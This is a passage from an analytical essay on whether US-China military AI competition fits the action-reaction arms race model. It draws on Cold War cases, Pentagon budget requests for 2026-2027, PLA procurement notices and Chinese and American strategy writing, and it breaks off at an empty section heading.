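During the 1970s, Soviet ICBMs became more numerous and accurate, and American officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos. They called this the window of vulnerability. President Carter supported the American MX missile largely because of the Soviet build-up. His administration planned to build 200 of them and move each one among 23 shelters so that the Soviet Union wouldn't know where to aim.

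People in Utah and Nevada objected to having the shelters there, and President Reagan dropped that plan in 1981. His administration considered other ways to protect the missiles, then decided to put 100 in existing silos. Congress limited the number to 50. The United States deployed these in slightly modified Minuteman silos, the type whose vulnerability had been the main argument for a new way of basing missiles.

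Soviet missiles help to explain why the MX programme began, but not how it ended. Putting new missiles in vulnerable silos made little sense as a way to protect American missiles from attack. It is easier to understand as a compromise between an air force that wanted the missile, residents who did not want the shelters and a Congress that was unwilling to pay for more. This supports Senghaas on the number of missiles and where they went, but not his complete rejection of the action-reaction explanation, because the case for the MX would have been much weaker without the Soviet build-up.

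The fear behind the MX programme was also exaggerated. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reports that the window of vulnerability never existed. As with the missile gap, the United States was partly reacting to something the Soviet Union had not done.

### Research races and the atomic bomb

Rivalry may affect a state's military research more than the number of weapons it buys. Koubi (1999), in *Military Technology Races*, argues that rivalry between superpowers often takes the form of a race for technological superiority, because a major innovation can suddenly change the balance of power. For example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, might have made Soviet nuclear forces much less valuable if it had worked. A government that waits for its rival to deploy such a weapon may be too late, so it has reason to react while the weapon is still being researched.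 Koubi's study of research spending found evidence of rivalry.

David Kinsella also found signs of rivalry in the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union sent to other countries, though the link was loose. This is unsurprising because a superpower's shipments also depend on what its clients ask for and whether they are at war. Both studies are evidence against Senghaas's view that armament is wholly inner-directed, but neither shows that rivalry determines how many weapons a state builds for itself.

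The most famous research race was for the atomic bomb, though for much of it only one side was pursuing a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that powerful uranium bombs might be possible and that Germany might be pursuing them. The fear was reasonable, because the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938 and the German army was funding research.

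In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and German work continued only on a small scale. That year the United States began the Manhattan Project, its full-scale effort to build a bomb. The Americans did not know that Germany was no longer making a serious effort to build one, and they found strong evidence of this only in November 1944, when an intelligence mission seized German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

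The Manhattan Project continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left because his reason for taking part no longer applied, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. By then the project had other purposes, including ending the war with Japan and, for some officials, gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union. It had also cost about $2 billion, which would have been hard to justify without a result.

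Researchers can use dated documents to separate these stages. Until late 1944, the Manhattan Project was largely a reaction to what American leaders believed about Germany, even though that belief had been out of date for two years. After that, the German threat no longer explains the project. A researcher who had only the two countries' annual spending would see American spending rise sharply while German spending stayed low, and might wrongly conclude that Germany had never mattered.

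### What cases can establish

A well-documented case can show that a particular decision was a reaction, which a correlation between budgets cannot do. It can also show that different parts of a programme had different causes, as with the MX. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that states always, or never, react to each other's arms.

Case studies cannot show how often states react to their rivals, because historians don't choose cases at random. Suppose the two sides react strongly to each other in five of 20 rivalries. If historians write about the six most dramatic build-ups, and these include all five, their readers would think that strong reactions occur in five rivalries out of six, when the true figure is one in four. The bias can also run the other way, since a scholar who wants to show that domestic forces drive armament can pick programmes that outlived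 their original purpose.

A study's starting date matters as much as its choice of case. In the early 1960s the United States had far more ICBMs than the Soviet Union. In a study that starts then, the Soviet build-up can look like a reaction to American superiority. The institute's study starts in the late 1960s, when the Soviet Union was catching up, so the same build-up looks like the first move. Wohlstetter's count of forecasts starts in 1962, just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the best-known American overestimate.

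Archives overrepresent reactions to rivals, because officials write memos when they respond to a rival but rarely record ignoring one. Historians have also seen more American papers than Soviet ones, so they can follow arguments within the US government in detail, while Soviet policy may look more unified than it was. For military AI, most comparable papers are still secret in every country, so researchers have to infer motives from what governments buy and publish.

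## What budgets and procurement records show about military AI

Governments publish some of what they spend on military AI, so budgets are an obvious place to look for evidence of an arms race. Scharre examined them in 2021, when American spending on military AI was small. The Pentagon has since asked for far more, although Congress has not approved most of it.

### Scharre's spending test

Bloomberg Government, which tracks federal spending, estimated AI-related research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a US defence budget of more than $700 billion. Wallace reserved the term "arms race" for military spending that grows by more than about 10 percent a year. Scharre cited the Bloomberg estimate in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* and concluded that AI spending was "nowhere near large enough" to qualify.

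But Scharre's figure is AI's share of the defence budget, while Wallace's threshold is a growth rate for the whole budget. If AI spending had doubled the following year, total defence spending would have risen by only 0.7 percent. To raise the total by 10 percent on its own, AI spending would have had to increase by about $70 billion, to fifteen times its 2020 level. AI spending was so small that it could hardly have pushed budget growth past Wallace's threshold, even if the United States and China had been matching each other's every purchase. Scharre's figure does show that AI was not causing the kind of spiral in which rivals spend ever more of their national wealth on arms and gain little over each other.

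In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre estimated that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defence budget. One percent of the 2025 budget is $8.6 billion, which implies that AI spending had grown by about 11 percent a year since 2020, before inflation. The estimate is too rough to establish the growth rate with much precision, since the rate would be below 7 percent if the true share was 0.8 percent and nearly 16 percent if it was 1.2 percent.

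The interview's published summary calls the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces whose organisational culture is better at putting AI to use. If that is right, budgets are a poor guide to who is ahead, because an army can give every officer a commercial AI model for much less than the price of a warship, or spend billions on computers that few of its units use. The two countries could still be reacting to each other in such a competition, since a general may speed up adoption after seeing a rival do the same.

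### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

The US government's fiscal year starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2027 has already begun. Most defence money comes from annual appropriations, which normally need 60 votes in the Senate. The Trump administration has also relied on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives these totals, in billions of dollars before inflation:

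| | 2025 actual | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Growth, 2025–26 | Growth, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | 848.3 | 857.6 | 1,100.0 | 1.1% | 28.3% |
| Reconciliation | 1.8 | 151.5 | 350.0 | – | 131% |
| Total, including $11.8 billion of supplemental funds in 2025 | 861.9 | 1,009.1 | 1,450.0 | 17.1% | 43.7% |

Growth of 17 percent in 2026 is well above Wallace's threshold, even allowing for inflation. But almost all of it came from a reconciliation law passed in July 2025. According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Pentagon can commit that money at any time up to fiscal 2029. If we spread the law's $151.5 billion evenly over 2026 to 2029, the budget grew by only about 4 percent in 2026, which is normal by Wallace's standard.

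The 2027 request is far above the threshold, but AI is not the main reason. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $350 billion the department requests through reconciliation into eight parts. AI, drones and defences against drones account for $102.5 billion. The largest part, at $113.1 billion, is for the defence industry, including supplies of critical minerals. Without the $102.5 billion, the total request would still grow by 34 percent.

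Wallace also required both rivals' spending to surge at the same time. China's spending grew by about 5.4 percent a year between 2008 and 2022. If it is still growing at about that rate, even a 44 percent American increase would not count as an arms race under his definition.

### AI and autonomy in the 2027 request

The Department of War asks for $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Most of this is for what it calls an AI Arsenal, a set of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres, with extra commercial computing when needed. It lists autonomous and remotely operated systems separately:

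| | Request, $ billion | Share of total request | Part that depends on reconciliation, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal | 46.0 | 3.2% | 46.0 |
| Other AI and command networks | 12.5 | 0.9% | At most 2.9 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 3.7% | 39.2 |
| Total | 112.5 | 7.8% | 85.2 to 88.1 |

AI's share of the 2027 request is 4 percent, nearly six times the share Scharre reported for 2020. Without the AI Arsenal, the share is about 1 percent, close to his 2025 estimate. The comparison with 2020 is loose because Bloomberg Government counted research and development, while the new figure includes data centres and command networks. The 2027 request for AI research is only $2.2 billion, although some of what Bloomberg Government counted as research may now come under other headings.

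The AI funding that Congress enacted for 2026 is harder to separate out. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress added $3.7 billion for early-stage research, but this covered materials, hypersonic propulsion, counter-drone systems and sensors as well as AI. Applying Scharre's 1 percent to the 2026 total gives a rough estimate of $10 billion for AI. The 2027 request would increase that to almost six times as much with the AI Arsenal, but by only about a quarter without it. Even the larger increase would add just 5 percent to the total defence budget, so AI alone would still not meet Wallace's threshold.

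The growth rate of Pentagon drone funding depends on which budget line we use. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and develops drones, received $225.9 million in 2026. The 2027 request for it is $54.6 billion, a rise of 24,070 percent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. ExecutiveGov reports that the whole request for drones and counter-drone systems is more than $74 billion, three times the 2026 level. The DAWG's growth rate is much higher mostly because its 2026 budget was so small.

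The AI Arsenal's growth rate is even less useful. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* covers the part of the plan in the procurement budget. That line had no money in 2025 or 2026, so any sum would be an infinite increase. Separate Pentagon offices had already bought AI computers as they needed them, so the new budget line doesn't mean that spending started from nothing.

### What Congress has funded

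By early December 2026 Congress had not enacted the 2027 defence budget. The Pentagon began the fiscal year under a temporary law that freezes spending levels until 11 December, as Hadley reports in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (2026). CSIS explains that such laws normally bar the department from starting new programmes and do not extend reconciliation funding. This is a serious obstacle for the AI Arsenal, whose entire $46 billion depends on reconciliation.

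A new reconciliation law now looks unlikely. In August the House and Senate were considering budget plans with $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, about a sixth of what the administration wanted. Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in November's elections (Forecast International). Later that month Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defence budget would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). A budget of $1 trillion would be slightly below the 2026 total but 17 percent above that year's annual appropriations.

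Congress may still provide some of the drone money in another way. The Senate Appropriations Committee has proposed an extra $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for the task force that defends against drones. If the $3 billion is added to the $1 billion that the Pentagon requested through annual appropriations, the DAWG's budget would be almost 18 times its 2026 level but only 7 percent of the Pentagon's total request for it.

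Total spending on drones and counter-drone systems would hardly change, even if Congress made the DAWG's budget many times larger. If the requested $74 billion is three times the 2026 level, 2026 spending was about $25 billion. Without reconciliation funding, the request falls to about $21 billion, and the committee's extra $5 billion would bring it to about $26 billion.

If China responds to the requested $46 billion AI Arsenal as if it already existed, it will be reacting to computers that the United States may never buy, much as the United States once reacted to Soviet bombers that did not exist.

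### Chinese procurement notices

The most detailed public evidence on what China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys comes from procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of requests for proposals, in which the PLA described what it wanted and invited suppliers to bid, published in 2023 and 2024. Another CSET study uses 2,857 AI-related notices of contract awards from the same two years. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) summarises both studies and a Newsweek article on CSET's research. The article describes China as relying on universities and private companies for military AI.

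The PLA's dependence on universities and companies fits the technological imperative, because it ties military purchases to progress in civilian AI. But we would also expect it from an army that feared the United States and wanted the best available technology quickly. The content of the requests is more informative. A request for software to find American aircraft carriers would suggest that the PLA had a particular rival in mind, whereas almost any army might request translation software. Even the carrier software might be a response to ships that the United States has operated for decades rather than to American AI.

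Public notices also leave out secret purchases. The PLA has the most reason to conceal systems it designed to defeat American weapons, so the notices may make Chinese purchases look more like ordinary modernisation, and less like a reaction to the United States, than they are.

The number of notices is also a poor measure of spending. A small contract to label photographs counts as much as a large one for software that controls a drone swarm. The count can also rise because the PLA publishes more of its contracts or divides large projects into smaller ones. A request shows only that some part of the PLA wants a system, and an award shows that it has chosen a supplier, but not that the system works or that troops use it. The notices are therefore better evidence of what the PLA wants from AI than of how far it has adopted the technology.

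### Whether the two sides' purchases track each other

Replicator, the drone programme the Pentagon announced in 2023, is the best American candidate for a reaction to China. Defense One (2026) describes it as a strategic counter to China. The programme struggled because Congress criticised its slow progress and it lacked a permanent home in the Pentagon and steady funding. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved it and moved the work to the DAWG.

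China helps to explain why Replicator began, but not the budgets that followed. On 3 February 2026, President Trump signed the law that completed the 2026 defence budget, which included $225.9 million for the DAWG. In April his administration requested about 240 times as much. The threat from Chinese drones probably didn't grow nearly that much in the interval. The request may still have been a delayed reaction, since a government can worry about a rival for years before its officials agree on what to buy. In that case, American institutions caused the delay, and the timing of the request is weak evidence of what China was doing.

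The president also chose the size of the budget before the Pentagon published its contents. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes his 7 January announcement that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. The Pentagon sent Congress the detailed figures on 21 April. Officials may have had most of the plans ready, but a round total that rises by half does not look like it was calculated from an assessment of China's forces.

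The drone request suggests that recent wars mattered at least as much as China. The Department of War calls drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and says it is building on lessons from recent conflicts. Of the $53.6 billion it wants for drones through reconciliation, $14.4 billion is for defences against them, including protection for more than 250 sites. That money is a response to other countries' weapons, but not necessarily China's, since many countries and armed groups now have drones. Only $4.5 billion is for the part most closely connected to AI, the software and other technology that helps autonomous systems work together.

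The Department of War gives two different justifications for the AI Arsenal. Its overview says the United States needs it to "win the AI arms race", which sounds like the action-reaction model. Its document on the reconciliation request says the department has been buying computers in disconnected clusters, which it calls inefficient and too expensive to continue. The second reason would apply even if China had no military AI. The department may sincerely believe both, but neither document connects the $46 billion to an estimate of Chinese computing power.

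Congress also has mixed reasons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins with the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then lists American weaknesses, including low munitions stocks, limited industrial capacity and slow purchases of new technology. A lawmaker could want to fix these weaknesses because of what China might do in a war, without responding to any recent Chinese purchase.

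The two years of PLA notices span the announcement of Replicator, so researchers could check whether the PLA asked for more drone swarms or counter-drone systems afterwards. But the notices begin in January 2023, just over a month after the release of ChatGPT, which made AI more attractive to organisations of every kind. A rise in AI purchases later that year could be a response to either event. Researchers might separate the two by comparing requests for counter-drone systems with requests for office software. If only the counter-drone requests rose after the announcement, a reaction to Replicator would be the more likely explanation.

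These records give some support to the idea that the United States had China in mind when it started buying AI-enabled weapons, but much less to the idea that American purchases rise and fall with China's. The PLA procurement notices cover only two years, which is too short a period to show whether the PLA started buying with the United States in mind or whether its purchases rise and fall with American ones.

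### Obstacles to a direct statistical test

Scharre's estimate and CSET's notices each cover one country, so neither can show whether the two countries are reacting to each other. A direct test would need comparable figures for both countries over many years, to check whether each side's purchases help to predict the other's.

Two years of Chinese procurement notices provide 24 monthly counts. With 24 independent observations, a correlation has to be above about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss many weaker relationships. But armed forces plan much of their spending a year or more ahead, so the monthly counts are not independent and may reflect only two or three decisions about how much AI to buy. Weekly counts would add data points, but they would reflect the same few decisions.

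Secrecy makes both sides' spending records incomplete. The reconciliation request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", described publicly only as money to "accelerate disruptive capabilities". CSIS notes that the Pentagon has released limited information about the large sums it wants to manage centrally, which include all the AI and drone money in the request. If the same fraction of spending were secret every year, a test could still detect changes in spending. But as competition intensifies, governments may classify more of their work, and published spending could then level off.

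Researchers also have no agreed unit for measuring AI. Dollars are a poor unit because the price of computing changes quickly. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves in two years, a country that doubles its computing power in that time will show no increase in spending. Contract counts don't reflect the size of the contracts, and drone counts don't reflect how well the drones' software works. Researchers could therefore find a reaction with one measure and none with another.

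AI spending is also hard to separate from the larger programmes that contain it. The American figure of $58.5 billion combines AI with command networks, and the $54 billion for autonomous systems includes drones that people fly by remote control. Even official labels vary. The Department of War's overview gives $20.6 billion as the cost of counter-drone systems, but its budget slides give the same sum for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems", including a drone that refuels aircraft. If officials change what they count as AI from one year to the next, existing spending may appear as new spending in a test.

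Even with better data, fast spending growth in both countries would not prove that either was reacting to the other, because both might be buying commercial AI that had become more useful. A rise in American spending right after a rise in Chinese spending would also be ambiguous, since China's budget process could be faster.

The deadlock in Congress may be better evidence than either country's growth rate, because it resembles the outside influence that Canen and Ramsay's method requires. Congress has held up the AI Arsenal largely because of American politics, including opposition to the war with Iran, worries about the deficit and a dispute over voter identification. If Chinese purchases depend heavily on American ones, they should grow more slowly over the next few years than if Congress had approved the money.

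Researchers would still have to estimate what China would otherwise have bought, perhaps by comparing AI with military technologies that the deadlock did not affect. They would also need Chinese procurement notices from after 2024. The result could mislead if Beijing responds to what the Pentagon requests and largely ignores what Congress provides. The Democratic victory could also change what Beijing expects from the United States in ways unrelated to AI.

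## What strategy documents and military writing show

Chinese officers and engineers discuss in journals why their military wants AI, and American officials publish strategies that describe the threats they see. Budgets and procurement notices rarely record such reasons, so the journals and strategies contain the best public evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other. However, many of the people who wrote them were also asking for money.

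### Chinese writing on military AI

In late 2014 Chuck Hagel, then US Secretary of Defense, introduced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep American military superiority through new technology, particularly AI and autonomous weapons. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second combined stealth, precision weapons and battle networks. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

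*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, looks for the effect of both events in 140 Chinese articles. These are all the articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database with the Chinese words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked for Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

The oldest article, from 1988, discussed American software to help commanders make decisions and urged China to have "some sense of urgency". Chinese defence writers then showed little interest in the subject until 2015, when the number of articles began to rise quickly. Of the 140 articles, 90 mention the United States. Writers referred to it more often than to Russia, Japan, Israel and all other foreign countries combined.

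Many of the writers feared falling behind. Hu Xiaofeng, of the PLA's National Defence University, co-wrote the sample's most cited article, on AlphaGo and its military potential. In another article, Hu warned that a country that falls behind in military AI may never catch up, because war may not give it time.

The same writers admired the United States and studied its policies, projects and even its terminology. China's national AI plan of July 2017 closely resembled two White House reports from the year before. Most of the writers wanted to narrow the American lead and said little about overtaking the United States, even as American commentators were warning that China was winning.

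### How much the rise in output shows

The timing of the increase suggests a reaction, but the number of articles is small. Even if all 140 had appeared from 2015 onwards, that would be fewer than 18 a year, so one journal's special issue could noticeably change a year's total. The count also needs to be compared with Chinese articles on other uses of AI. If articles about AI in medicine increased just as fast, excitement about AI in general would explain the rise better than fear of the United States.

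The search terms may exaggerate the later part of the increase. In October 2017 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on the PLA to speed up "military intelligentization", its term for building AI into weapons, command, training and logistics. After that, Chinese officers had a good reason to put "intelligent" and "military" in the titles of their papers, whatever they thought of the Third Offset.

Yearly counts cannot separate the effect of the Third Offset from that of AlphaGo, because the two events were about sixteen months apart. A response to the Third Offset would fit the action-reaction model, since it was a rival's military programme, but AlphaGo was a civilian program that played a board game, so a response to it would fit the technological imperative at least as well.

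The articles are also a better measure of public discussion than of effort. Elsa Kania, who studies Chinese military innovation, notes in a paper for the Hoover Institution that a state programme, the 863 Plan, supported early AI-related research from the late 1980s. The Lancaster sample contains hardly any articles from the years that followed.

### A sequence of apparent reactions

Kania argues that the PLA's response to the Third Offset shaped its priorities under Xi. But the Third Offset was itself a response, to Chinese and Russian battle networks and to weapons meant to keep American forces at a distance. American concern about China's AI plan then strengthened calls for a US national strategy. The main steps, with other possible reasons for each, are:

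| Date | Step | Evidence of a reaction | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | The United States announces the Third Offset | Defence leaders feared that China and Russia were catching up | New civilian technology gave armed forces new options |
| July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan | The plan followed AlphaGo and resembled the White House reports | The plan covers the whole economy |
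| October 2017 | Xi calls for faster intelligentization | PLA strategists had closely studied the Third Offset | The PLA had been modernising for decades |
| February 2019 | The United States launches the American AI Initiative | Concern about China had influenced the debate | AI promised economic growth |

This sequence is better evidence of mutual reaction than anything in the two countries' budgets, because the steps alternate and people on each side cited the other. It doesn't show how large the reactions were. Kania writes only that concern about Western AI catalysed Chinese state support "to some extent". The first step was a response to missiles, sensors and networks rather than to Chinese AI, so an AI race may have begun as part of an older military contest.

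Some of the PLA's plans are clearly aimed at American forces. An exhibit on future warfare in China's Military Museum depicts a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier, but the swarm is a response to a weapon the United States has had for generations. Kania gives an example closer to an action-reaction race in electronic warfare, where concern about American efforts partly prompted the PLA's interest in AI that can adapt to an enemy's jamming and signals.

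### The gap as a reason to speed up

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* covers 58 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. These experts feared that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, make its command systems more vulnerable and leave it less time to respond to an attack. They named specific causes, including an AI-enabled American anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks.

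The experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares their fears to the missile gap, when the United States reacted to Soviet missiles that did not exist. The experts also often cited the American lead as a reason to speed up Chinese research and investment.

If that argument influences Chinese policy, the version of Richardson's model in which states react to the gap between them fits better than his main version. Suppose the United States has 100 units of military AI and China has 60, but Chinese planners think the United States has 130. With a reaction coefficient of 0.1, and ignoring the model's other terms, China adds 7 units a year instead of the 4 the real gap would produce.

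Now suppose the United States stops at 100 and Chinese planners learn the true figure. China still adds 4 units in the first year because it is behind. An American official could easily conclude that China had ignored the American restraint, although China had been reacting to the American level and would slow down as the gap closed. CSET says it is unclear whether, or how far, China would hold back if the United States did.

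CSET advises Washington to avoid arms racing but also to preserve the American lead by limiting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. These aims may conflict, because the limits that make it harder for China to build military AI also preserve the gap that Chinese experts cite when they ask for more investment.

### How American officials refer to China

Student researchers working for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research found that competition with China underlies the defence AI policies of both the Biden and Trump administrations (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*, 2026). Biden ordered tests and risk assessments for AI and promoted an international declaration on its responsible military use. Trump has concentrated on removing regulations, and his AI Action Plan prioritises countering Chinese influence in international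 governance bodies.

The two administrations shared a concern about China but adopted very different policies. Chinese AI improved between them, so the policy change may have been partly a reaction to China. But the change of president explains more directly why the United States went from adding rules to removing them.

Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, uses the word "race" five times in the Department of War's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 but gives little detail about the rival. He never names China, referring only to "adversaries" and "the enemy". He uses the phrase "AI arms race" once, when telling programme managers to buy systems with replaceable parts.

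Hegseth writes that the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector, which is close to the technological imperative. He orders monthly reports on how fast the department deploys AI and wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. None of these metrics compares the department with the PLA. He also addresses domestic disputes, for example by banning models with ideological "tuning" and demanding that suppliers allow any lawful use of their AI.

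The memo's public text doesn't mention China, so it is weak evidence that the department based its deadlines on Chinese progress. The omission is not conclusive, because Hegseth refers to classified annexes that may discuss China at length, and every senior reader would have known which adversary mattered most.

Hegseth was more dramatic in public. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that the department issued this memorandum and two related ones on 9 January, and that Hegseth gave a speech about its plans on 12 January. Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes him as saying that the department had been running "a peacetime science fair while our adversaries are running a wartime arms race". Three days earlier he had told commanders to build on America's lead. His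 emphasis changed with his audience, though both statements could be true, since a country can be ahead but moving too slowly.

French officials make a public case for military AI that doesn't rest on matching a rival's programme, though they may have Russia in mind without saying so. Grantland and colleagues report that France's armed forces ministry warned in 2019 that without AI it would miss a major technological turning point and lose its operational advantage. French officials also want to protect their troops and to depend less on other countries for important technology.

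### An innovation race

Schmid and colleagues base their case for the term "geopolitical innovation race" on 34 strategy papers from the United States, China and the European Union. Such a race differs from an arms race in four ways:

| Feature | Arms race | Geopolitical innovation race |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | One side's gain is the other's loss | Rivals compete for an advantage but can also gain by cooperating |
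| Participants | States that act as single units | Networks of government bodies, companies and universities |
| Motives | Security | Security, economic growth and status |
| View of AI | A weapon | A key technology with many uses |

In the papers, all three powers present AI more often as a means to prosperity and national influence than as a weapon. Some AI weapons do appear, such as the "killer bees" mentioned in one Chinese document. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a summary from the research group where Schmid works, adds that governments have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them.

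The finding about mixed motives is convincing for AI policy as a whole. It is less informative about armed forces, because the 34 papers include plans for universities and civilian industry, where we would expect economic aims. An army could still be reacting to its rival while the trade ministry pursues growth. A government seeking status may also be reacting to a rival, if it wants a prestigious technology mainly because the rival has it.

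The concept is broad enough to cover cases with no rival. Schmid and Mahlberg (2025), in *AI for border control*, apply it to projects such as BorderForce, which the EU funds to automate border surveillance. The stated threats include smuggling, human trafficking and terrorism. Governments thus also adopt AI for security reasons that don't involve an opposing army. But because the concept covers both border cameras and drone swarms, it can't be used to identify which governments are reacting to each other.

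Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from similar texts. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, they studied narratives about AI in American, Chinese and EU documents. Their results reinforce expectations of an intensifying race between the United States and China, with status as a possible driver and the EU as more of a bystander. Lambach also worked on the study of 34 papers, and the two results are compatible because a contest can intensify even if its participants want growth and prestige as well as security.

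The answer may also differ between uses of military AI. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection of short academic contributions, rejects the idea of a single AI arms race and describes overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. A country might react strongly to its rival's AI in air defence but not at all to its AI in logistics. Strategy papers about AI in general would not show this difference.

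### Three explanations applied to both powers

In her book for SETA, a Turkish think tank, Shkurti Özdemir looks beyond strategy papers and compares American and Chinese data, computing power, talent, research, patents and investment. She then applies each of Buzan's three explanations, and adds private companies, which Buzan had not emphasised, to the domestic-structure explanation.

She finds that external threats and internal motives both matter, but she ranks the technological imperative above them, and it is hard to see how the evidence could support that ranking. If technical progress is the setting for the other two processes, it is present in every decision, but it did not necessarily cause more of them. It can explain why most large armed forces are adopting AI. It explains less well why one of them speeds up in a particular year or chooses a weapon suited to a particular enemy.

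### When civilian AI looks military

In his Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) describes how commercial technology and rivalry could work together. Foreigners find it hard to tell a country's civilian AI from its military AI, so a government may treat its rival's civilian progress as a threat and respond to it.

Kot argues that this difficulty depends on a country's politics as well as on the technology. It grows when civilian and military industries work closely together, and when the state has more power over private firms, because it can then press them to help the armed forces. Both have happened in China under Xi.

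His evidence is the history of American export controls. From the 1990s, the United States generally approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly help its military. As officials found it harder to tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones, they relied less on this distinction. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China as a whole. American officials said the target was China's military, while critics saw an attempt to hold back its entire economy.

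This explains one important American reaction, but export controls are different from military AI adoption. In Richardson's terms, they are meant to reduce the rival's arms rather than add to one's own. Kot also warns that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory. American officials may have started to see Chinese firms as military because they already regarded China as a threat. Comparing China with a friendly country whose firms work closely with its armed forces would help show whether the hostility matters more than the blurred line between firms and the military.

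Kot writes about American fears of China, but the Chinese response to AlphaGo looks like a similar fear of America. PLA researchers saw a civilian program from an American-owned laboratory and considered what it could do in a command post. If such fears are common, a civilian breakthrough can speed up military adoption both by giving armies a better tool and by making them worry about what a rival will do with it. In that case, evidence that adoption follows commercial progress would not rule out that armies are also reacting to rivals.

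### From texts to causes

People who write about military AI usually believe in it. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* acknowledges that the writers it samples are mostly advocates and do not speak for the PLA. There are exceptions, such as Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But an officer who thinks AI is overrated is more likely to write about something else, and so be missing from the sample.

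Some writers also stand to gain from a larger budget. The Lancaster study quotes Wang Li as saying that China "urgently needs to catch up" with the United States. Wang worked for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned company that, according to Kania, has tested swarms of up to 200 drones. Wang may have been sincere, but a defence company benefits if its government believes the country is falling behind.

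*Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes American politicians who cite China when they oppose AI regulation. They have similar incentives, since some would presumably oppose it anyway. Schmid and her colleagues make the same point about researchers and firms that appeal to nationalism for funding and political support.

Because writers have so many reasons to mention the United States, each mention is weak evidence of a reaction. Suppose that 70 percent of Chinese articles would mention it if China were adopting AI mainly in response to American programmes, and 55 percent would if Chinese officers were only looking for advanced examples. An article that mentions the United States then multiplies the odds of a reaction by 70/55, or about 1.27, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 56 percent. Further articles would each add less evidence, because the writers read each other's work and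 have similar incentives.

The PLA would have reason to copy American methods even if it did not fear them, because it has little recent combat experience and has long studied how other armed forces fight. Chinese writers also study Israel, Britain and South Korea. Jammers built to defeat the Pentagon's drones are clearly meant to counter them, but an army that builds decision software like the Pentagon's may be copying a good idea.

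Imitation can still make one country's adoption depend on the other's. If the Pentagon fields more AI, the PLA has more to copy, and a statistical test might show a positive reaction coefficient. A US slowdown would help distinguish imitation from fear. If China were acting out of fear, it might feel safer and slow down too, but if it were imitating, it would have fewer American examples and might copy commercial companies or other armies instead.

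Researchers could learn more from the published articles by sorting them by what they recommend. The case for a reaction would be much stronger if proposals to counter a particular American system regularly appeared soon after the Pentagon revealed it, while the number of proposals stayed flat in areas where the Pentagon had done nothing new. Even then, the articles would show what experts proposed, not what the PLA decided to do.

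### Internal evidence that could settle the question

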